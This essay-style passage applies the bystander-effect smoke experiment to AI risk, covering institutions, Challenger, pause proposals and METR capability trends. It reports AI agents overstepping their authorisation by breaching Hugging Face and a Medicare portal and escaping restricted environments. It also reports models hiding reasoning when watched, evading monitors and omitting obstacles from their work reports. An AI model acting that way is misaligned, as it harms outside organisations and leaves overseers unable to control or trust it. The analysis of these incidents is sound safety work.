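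If people learned that their colleagues were more worried than expected, those hiding their fear should become more willing to speak, but their own estimates of the risk should not change. Those who had relied on others' calm should raise their estimates. People who had judged the arguments for themselves should change their estimates less, though probably still somewhat, since it is reasonable to give some weight to what informed colleagues think. To detect people whose worry had already faded, the study would also need to question new recruits in their first week and again a year later.

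A survey of AI company employees should ask about stopping as well as about danger. It could ask each employee whether the company should pause if its rivals also paused, whether it should pause if they didn't, and how colleagues would answer both questions. If most employees favoured a joint pause, few favoured pausing alone, and everyone guessed this correctly, they would not be misreading one another. If most favoured pausing even alone, but each thought that few colleagues agreed, Yudkowsky's account would fit them far better than it fits the students in the 1968 experiment.

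## Institutions and states in place of individuals

A student in the waiting room could both see the smoke and report it. In an AI company, an engineer may notice a warning sign that only executives can act on, and the executives may believe that only governments can deal with the underlying danger. Even if most employees wanted a pause, few could order one. The student's counterpart could therefore be a researcher inside a company, a company among its rivals, or a state among other states.

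| | Researcher in a company | Company among companies | State among states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs it can see | Tests and logs of unreleased models | Its own incidents, and those that rivals disclose | What companies report, plus its own testing and intelligence |
| Who is watching | Colleagues and managers | Rivals, investors, customers, regulators | Other governments and its own voters |
| Who has a duty to act | Staff, under company policy, and the managers who control the project | Directors and executives, under whatever law applies | Governments, towards their own citizens |
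| Is embarrassment a plausible brake? | Yes | On admitting mistakes, more than on stopping | Hardly |

The researcher's position is closest to the students'. Colleagues can see how he reacts, and a strange result from a model may be as ambiguous as vapour from a vent. Unlike the students, he may have a written duty to speak. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should raise safety concerns that discussion with colleagues hasn't resolved, and isolating someone for doing so counts as retaliation. The researcher still has to judge whether a concern is serious and whether someone else is already dealing with it, and calm colleagues can mislead him about both.

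Companies are less like the students because they don't all see the same evidence. All three members of a naive group saw the same smoke, whereas each developer sees its own test results and often learns of a rival's only if the rival publishes them. A rival that reports no incidents may have had none, or it may have had several and told nobody. Embarrassment could well delay a company from admitting that its model has done harm, but it explains less well why companies keep building, given what they would lose to competitors by stopping.

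### Named responders, deadlines and auditors

Institutions can remove some of the reasons the students stayed in their seats. They can make a particular person responsible, like the fire wardens Grace proposed, so that nobody can assume the job belongs to someone else. Like a compulsory fire drill, a duty to report within a fixed time lets people act without seeming afraid, and it lets an engineer report before he is sure. An outside auditor can help by reading the logs himself instead of judging by how relaxed the staff seem. But an auditor who wants the company's business again next year has his own reason not to raise an alarm.

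Relying on one responder means that no other agency will step in if it fails to act. Suppose five agencies learn of an incident, and each independently has a 30% chance of following it up. The chance that at least one does so is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Naming a single agency is an improvement only if that agency follows up more than 83% of incidents.

The agencies' choices probably aren't independent, though. If the cyber-security agency assumes that the AI regulator is handling the problem, and the AI regulator assumes that the cyber-security agency is, both stay out for the same kind of reason. The bystander effect then recurs among the agencies that were supposed to cure it. A sixth agency might make this worse, because the other five would have one more agency to rely on.

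### Who enforces precaution

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, asks who is responsible for ensuring that people take precautions. His principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions apply this principle routinely to familiar dangers. Pilots work through checklists, and emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

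There are no checklists for new dangers, so Price offers rules of thumb. Decision-makers should listen to experts, expect unwelcome news from them, and remember that people with interests at stake may attack the experts for delivering it. For example, hospital managers shouldn't be able to overrule their consultants on critical care, even if they find the consultants annoying.

His example of failure is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous.

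Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected on a conference call. According to Boisjoly and a colleague, who spoke to NPR a few weeks after the disaster, one official said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

The fatal mistake came after Boisjoly had spoken up. The smoke study never reached that stage, because each session ended with the first report. The managers' change of mind looks more like the experiment, but NASA was Thiokol's customer and made its displeasure plain, whereas the others in the smoke-filled room just sat calmly. The managers may have feared losing the contract, trusted NASA's judgement or wanted the argument to end.

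They also reported to managers who saw the risk very differently. Price recalls that NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA engineers, they put it at about one in 100. Making it easier for engineers to speak won't be enough if an organisation's leaders think a danger is a thousand times smaller than the engineers do.

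Price sees an important difference between AI and Challenger. Everyone knew whose job it was to get the launch decision right, but in 2023 he saw no institution with that job for AI. Until one existed, he argued, everyone who could influence the debate had to take responsibility. He included the journal *Nature*, which he criticised for an editorial that dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering.

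It is morally reasonable to say that every journal, academy and company shares this duty, but the claim is unlikely to get much done because it makes none of them responsible in particular. In the seizure study, the listeners who thought four others could help were the least likely to do so themselves.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without its usual safeguards. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. An agent running the model got around the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

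Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
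| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national cyber-security agency and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |

As far as the record shows, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach for most of the first 55 days, so neither embarrassment nor competition can explain why staff didn't report it during that time. The company found the breach while searching through old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face.

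The four weeks after 12 August are harder to explain. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry the same reason in October and added that the company had learned it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

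The hesitating witnesses in Rendsvig's model also held back because they wanted to be sure before speaking. But they hesitated because they were watching one another, and there is no sign of that here. The potential embarrassment also differed, since a student who reported the smoke would look foolish if it proved harmless, while OpenAI would look worse the more serious the breach was. A company might well delay out of shame at its own mistake, but this would be hard to distinguish from fear of lawsuits or lost customers.

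OpenAI's stated reason is plausible, although the extra weeks didn't produce a reliable account. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it was listing credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Either the facts were hard to establish or the investigation was poor. Either way, the agency would have been better off with an early, incomplete warning.

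OpenAI may simply have handled the breach as a routine software flaw, even though its own model had exploited the flaw. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had set out OpenAI's policy for telling other organisations about security flaws it finds in their software. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address meant for tips from the public. If OpenAI did handle the breach this way, the delay was an administrative failure and had little to do with anyone's opinion of anyone else.

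Diffusion of responsibility is a weak explanation for the company as a whole, because the company had no reason to think that somebody else would report the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Inside the company, the security, legal and research teams could each have left the job to the others, but Kwon's testimony and the government's documents don't show whether they did.

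The officials were slow partly for the reason OpenAI gave. On 19 September a minister's adviser asked the agency's head of cyber-security whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He said he had not, because his team had concentrated first on checking the report and fixing the problem. The adviser suggested briefing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised", so in this case worry about how things would look was a reason to tell more people.

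A named inbox hadn't guaranteed a quick response either, and nor had an audit. The minister responsible admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Two years earlier, the national auditor had rated the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

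On 10 November the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the recommendation was only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text sets no start date, and the government doesn't plan to introduce its AI law until 2027.

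OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting duty. A deadline that started when a company discovered an incident could have shortened the last four weeks of OpenAI's delay, but not the eight weeks before that.

### States and their rivals

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in the autumn, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

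Companies can still dispute what the rules require them to report. After its agents misbehaved in a separate incident involving a wiki, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web replied, in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, that the company had already signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

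In the United States, Illinois has a law on auditing AI developers, while the federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and imposes no legal penalty on a company that ignores its auditor. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

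Four days before the accord, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments evidently care how the talks look, but disagreeing over a name doesn't show that either is afraid to admit that AI is dangerous.

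Rival governments are in much the same position as the five developers in the earlier example. A government that fears falling behind needs evidence that its rival has slowed down and won't secretly speed up again. Knowing that the rival is frightened isn't enough, since a frightened rival may race harder.

Governments, like the students, worry about looking weak. But a state that looks weak may invite its rivals to press their advantage, so it can have sound strategic reasons to avoid looking weak, while a student who looked timid lost only some dignity. A student could also hand the problem over to whoever ran the building, but states have no higher authority that can take over and make all of them stop.

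States could still misread each other. Each government might take the other's spending on AI as a sign that it sees little danger, when both are alarmed and are racing because of each other. Direct talks could correct this, and an incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident with an AI agent for a deliberate attack. But even without these misunderstandings, each government would still want to be ahead.

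### The small groups inside institutions

A defender of the analogy can reply that companies and states make decisions through people, who often meet in small groups. A few managers on a conference call decided that Challenger should launch. If three students can mislead one another by looking calm, so can three directors, and their mistake would matter far more.

Rendsvig's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks the experiment is irrelevant to institutions. Like the experiment's subjects, the directors in the example misread one another's inaction, each taking the others' silence as approval.

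But the students in the experiment were strangers who sat for six minutes in near silence, and their only task was to fill in a form. People go to a meeting to talk. They can read the evidence beforehand, put a worry on the agenda, ask each member for a view, and return the next week to anything they missed. This should make private doubts easier to voice than they were in the experiment.

Other differences could make people in a meeting less likely to report a danger. A student who embarrassed himself didn't have to see the other two again, but a manager has to work with the same people the next day, and some of them may decide whether he is promoted. The students also had no ranks, so the experiment can't show how a junior engineer behaves when the head of the company looks bored. We therefore can't use its reporting rates to estimate how often a committee would miss a danger, or even to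 predict whether it would do better or worse than the students.

A committee could check whether it had gone wrong in the same way by having each member write down, before and after the meeting, how likely a disaster seemed. Members who arrived worried, said little and left reassured had probably misled one another. Those who said little but left still worried had more likely kept quiet out of embarrassment or fear for their jobs.

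## Danger that unfolds over years instead of minutes

The smoke study ran for only six minutes, and most of the gap between individuals and groups opened in the first two. By then, 55% of the students who were alone had reported the smoke, compared with one of the eight naive groups (12%). No other group reported it until the last two minutes, when two more did as the smoke grew thicker.

These counts are too small to show what the other five groups would have done with more time. Two of the seven groups that had not yet reported the smoke did so in the last two minutes. At that rate, on average fewer than one of the remaining five would still have been silent ten minutes later. At the slower rate of the first four minutes, three or four would still have been silent.

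The experiment gave people six minutes in a waiting room, so it can't show what a group does when it has years. People who worry about AI have had years to think it over, and may have years more. Between conversations they can read, change jobs or find others who agree with them.

### How time could help

Suppose a group has a 5% chance each month of starting to act on a danger. The chance that it has done nothing after *n* months is 0.95^*n*, which is the group formula from the smoke study with months in place of people. The chance that it has acted is 46% after one year and 84% after three. The group may seem unable to act in any particular month, but it is more likely than not to have acted within 14 months.

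This is roughly how Grace expects concern to grow, without an alarm in any particular month.

The calculation assumes that the chance stays the same. If people get used to the signs, it might instead fall by a tenth each month, from 5% to 4.5%, then to about 4%, and so on:

| Monthly chance of starting to act | Six months | One year | Three years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 26% | 46% | 84% | 100% |
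| Starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each month | 21% | 31% | 39% | 40% |

The two groups look much alike for the first six months. But the group that gets used to the signs will probably never act, and waiting beyond the third year adds less than one percentage point to its chance of acting.

Even the steady group may act too late. If the danger arrives after one year, the group has only a 46% chance of having started to respond by then. If the response takes time to work, the group has to start earlier. For example, if the danger is three years away and a law needs a year to take effect, the group has to start within two years, which lowers its chance of starting in time from 84% to 71%.

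### Warnings that come too early

In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a warning shot might shock the world into taking the danger from AI seriously. They think it more likely that no such event comes, that it comes too late, or that people respond in confused ways.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to warning signs that people had already seen. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceived researchers who were testing them. A research system from the company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that none of these systems posed a major danger, and that nobody knows whether they were really scheming or only playing a role. But they argue that people used to say they would treat such events as warnings, and that the world did nothing when the events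 happened.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an effect they named after Lemoine, in which an alarm raised too early makes later ones easier to dismiss. In science fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is a bright red line. Chatbots trained to imitate people made that claim before there was good reason to believe them, and companies responded by telling their models how to discuss the subject. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to a dull reddish-brown line that people learn to ignore and keep ignoring as it turns redder.

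Some of this learning is reasonable. Someone who has seen ten incidents pass harmlessly has reason to be calmer about an eleventh involving a similar system. But it is a mistake to stay just as calm as the systems become more capable, because that reason weakens.

The claim that this happens to every alarm about AI is too strong, though. Early opposition didn't silence the scientists who worried about recombinant DNA. In the smoke study, two of the three groups that reported the smoke did so only after sitting through several minutes of it. The small incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares list are a weak test of the claim because a sensible person could have ignored them, and the events of 2026 are a better one.

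### Incident, pause and release in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the incident report it published in August.

OpenAI then paused and restarted its work twice:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Extent |
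|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announces a two-week training pause | Partial stop: one kind of training |
| 28 August | Starts its largest planned training run, which it had put on hold | Restart |
| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | Release |
| 20 September | Pauses again after a second incident | Broad stop, but only for its most capable models |
| Late September | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | One release |
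| 1 October | Resumes training | Restart, with internet access blocked |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Release |

The August pause applied only to the reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the new model, is dated 3 September, less than a week after the large run began.

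The September pause went further. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and internal work in which the models could use tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During that time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the internet. The company says it fixed the weaknesses they found. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

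Neither pause was a full stop, even at OpenAI, which kept selling the models it had already released. Other developers kept training. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. The last run finished in September or October, around the time Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

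### Signs of escalation

OpenAI reacted more strongly to the second incident than to the first, although the second was smaller and OpenAI contained it. In the first, in July, another company disclosed the breach before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and OpenAI announced its pause a month later. In the second, in September, OpenAI paused more of its work and did so on the day of the incident. If OpenAI had been getting used to such incidents, its second response should have been weaker.

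OpenAI then scrapped a release because of how the model behaved in tests, without waiting for it to harm anyone outside the company. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI's staff also spent more time on safety and alignment. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how AI is changing its research, the company says that documented work in these areas rose by 77% between January and September. Growth picked up after the July attack. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

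Outside the companies, warnings became more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away, but some former sceptics have partly changed their minds. Mowshowitz's weekly round-up *AI #196* reports that by late November senators were calling for action and some joint guardrails were on the way.

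Christiano's warning could itself set off a Lemoine effect. If May 2027 passes without a disaster, many people will remember the warning as a false alarm, even though "a reasonable chance" of disaster also implies a substantial chance of none.

### Signs of habituation

The releases fit habituation better. OpenAI released a more capable flagship model after each incident, GPT-6 Astra 52 days after the July attack ended and GPT-6.2 Astra 58 days after the September incident.

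According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a related fault, poor communication about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been an improvement on GPT-6.1.

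In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released publicly to meet the "High" threshold in the company's own rules for the ability to help improve AI. OpenAI disclosed all this and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting the rating but doubted that the precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

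A week later he wrote that the release had been "lost in all this". Other news that month included a reported proof by Claude and Levent Alpoge of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This kind of distraction can make people respond less to a warning even if they haven't got used to it.

OpenAI's quick releases aren't clear proof of habituation. Commercial pressure could have produced them even if everyone at the company stayed as worried as before. OpenAI may also have solved enough of the problem to continue, like a student who sits back down because he has fixed a leaking steam pipe, not because he has become used to the smoke.

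Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem. The company says it found no route to the internet that its agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But in October, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

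On the whole, the events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the Lemoine effect. After one serious warning, the company responsible reacted more strongly to the next. But that reaction faded within weeks, and two incidents at one company are too few to establish a pattern.

Some evidence supports the prediction that people would respond in confused ways. Blocking internet access and improving monitoring make it harder for agents to break out, but don't make them less inclined to try. Holding back GPT-6.1, however, did address how the model itself behaved. Whether the warning came too late depends on how quickly AI is improving.

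### How fast AI is improving

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a person. On METR's original chart, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible kind of error would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, an error that large would shift the date of any milestone by only about five months. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

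Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looked.

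METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

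In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using data from inside Google and OpenAI, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. A forecast based on METR's chart and a general index of AI capability predicts task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap were constant, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

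OpenAI's figures look better at a lower standard of reliability. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Both results can be true, since a system that succeeds at half of its long tasks may still fail too often at short ones to reach 80% reliability. Both matter to someone worried about a system that can do research unsupervised.

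The evidence that progress has sped up comes mostly from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

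*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) also summarises METR's reasons why the estimate might be wrong. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

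Mowshowitz concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. He adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had barely sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

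For the group with a steady 5% chance of starting to act each month, the chance of starting in time varies widely across METR's range. Suppose the group had three years at the old pace, and so an 84% chance. If AI improves twice as fast, it has 18 months and a 60% chance. The chance is 76% at 1.3 times the old pace and 46% at three times.

Faster progress could also bring warnings more often. If they came twice as often and each had the same effect, the group's chance of starting in any given month would rise to about 10%, and its chance of starting within its 18 months would again be about 85%. But people outside the companies can respond only to warnings they see, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

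## The lack of a clear helping action

A student who thought the smoke might mean fire could walk out and tell someone, who would assure him that it "would be taken care of". Reporting the smoke met four conditions that make a helping action clear. The student already knew to do it. It was easy, requiring only a short walk and perhaps some embarrassment. It was sufficient, because his part ended once he had told someone. And a false report would have done little harm beyond wasting a few minutes.

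Some actions in AI come close to this. An engineer who finds something strange in a test log can tell a manager, and usually little is lost if it proves to be nothing. But telling someone may not be enough. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the safety tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model detected that it was being tested around half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

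The larger actions that people propose are further still from the walk down the corridor:

| Action | Who could take it | What it costs | Why informed people dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Researchers, developers and funders | Money and scarce experts | It may not keep up with AI, and may help make AI more powerful |
| Outside evaluation | Developers, or governments that require it | Access to company secrets | Models may behave differently in tests, and evaluators may be unable to block a release |
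| Regulation | Legislatures | Political effort and the burden on companies | Rules may come too late, or favour the companies that shape them |
| Coordinated slowdown | Leading developers, with government help | Later benefits from AI | Outsiders can't easily check how fast a company is advancing |
| Halt | Governments acting together | Benefits lost for as long as it lasts | A country that stays out could build the technology first |

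The actions also depend on one another. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in control. The proposal would work only with a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that the plan amounts to gradually improving today's methods and hoping for the best.

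### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) made the best-known proposal from a developer, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

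His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

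Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that he wasn't proposing to halt training.

Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. A 2023 open letter had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He compares studying the alignment of such weak models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

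This is a reasonable point about laboratory work, but governments could also have used the time. Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics moves as slowly as Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If lawmakers are that slow, starting in 2023 would have helped even if the models were then too simple to study.

The main objection to Amodei's plan for a speed limit on self-improving AI is that it may be impossible to verify. He modelled it on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty likewise left out underground nuclear tests because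 other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly answers this. It proposes laws based on five principles, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. An evaluator inside the company could check a waiting period more easily than a rate of progress. But this works only if developers admit evaluators, and Chinese developers may not. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

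China creates another difficulty, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down but also to stay ahead by using export controls on chips. The New Indian Express compares this plan with a mathematical model of a two-sided race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the other side races to catch up. That outcome ends when the side behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its supply of chips falls. The newspaper therefore thinks Amodei should have said more about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, since he gave it one sentence and gave chips three paragraphs. Export controls and sharing evidence can work together, though, because a longer lead would give the leader more time to pause while it tried to persuade its rival.

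Others distrust the source of the proposal. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* questions who would choose the evaluators and suggests the proposal may be an attempt to head off government regulation. Companies don't agree on what they need from governments either. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on limits, but Altman said they needn't wait for an exemption or new laws before starting.

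### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *The Lemoine Effect*, they argue that governments can act on ordinary warnings now, and that most of the remaining hope will be gone if governments wait for unambiguous evidence.

Yudkowsky thinks a slowdown isn't enough because alignment is too difficult. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, developers would have to hit a very precise target on the first try, and AI systems assigned to the research would miss key parts of the problem. If so, an extra year or two would probably be too little. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

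Amodei objects that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has reason to take the harm of delay seriously. But 80,000 Hours points out that during a halt on new models, people could keep using today's chatbots, which businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit.

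The argument about authoritarian states depends on the argument about safety. It would matter a great deal who built superintelligence first if a careful democracy could control it, but if nobody could, everyone would lose no matter who built it. So two people who are equally alarmed by a rival's progress can reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

### Whether a worried employee should quit

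People who agree that AI may kill everyone also disagree about smaller decisions. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, argued against what he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that worried companies should stop even if their rivals don't, and that worried employees should quit. Alexander puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and supports a global pause. But he thinks a pause probably won't happen, and in that case he wants the companies that care most about alignment to be ahead, so that they can use their lead to make AI safe.

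Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to racing. Anyone who believes they are the good guys can use the argument to justify going faster. Mowshowitz also disagrees with Alexander, and says that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. But he accepts that some actions that help win a pause could make things worse if no pause comes.

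In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) says Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a developer announces that it has stopped work on more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and products. If nobody follows, it resumes training. The developer would lose less than if it stopped for good, but it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

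Nobody in the waiting room could seriously claim that staying seated was the best way to fight the fire. But staying at an AI company and leaving it can both be sincere attempts to help, so an observer can't tell from the choice alone how worried the person is.

### Could safety measures make things worse?

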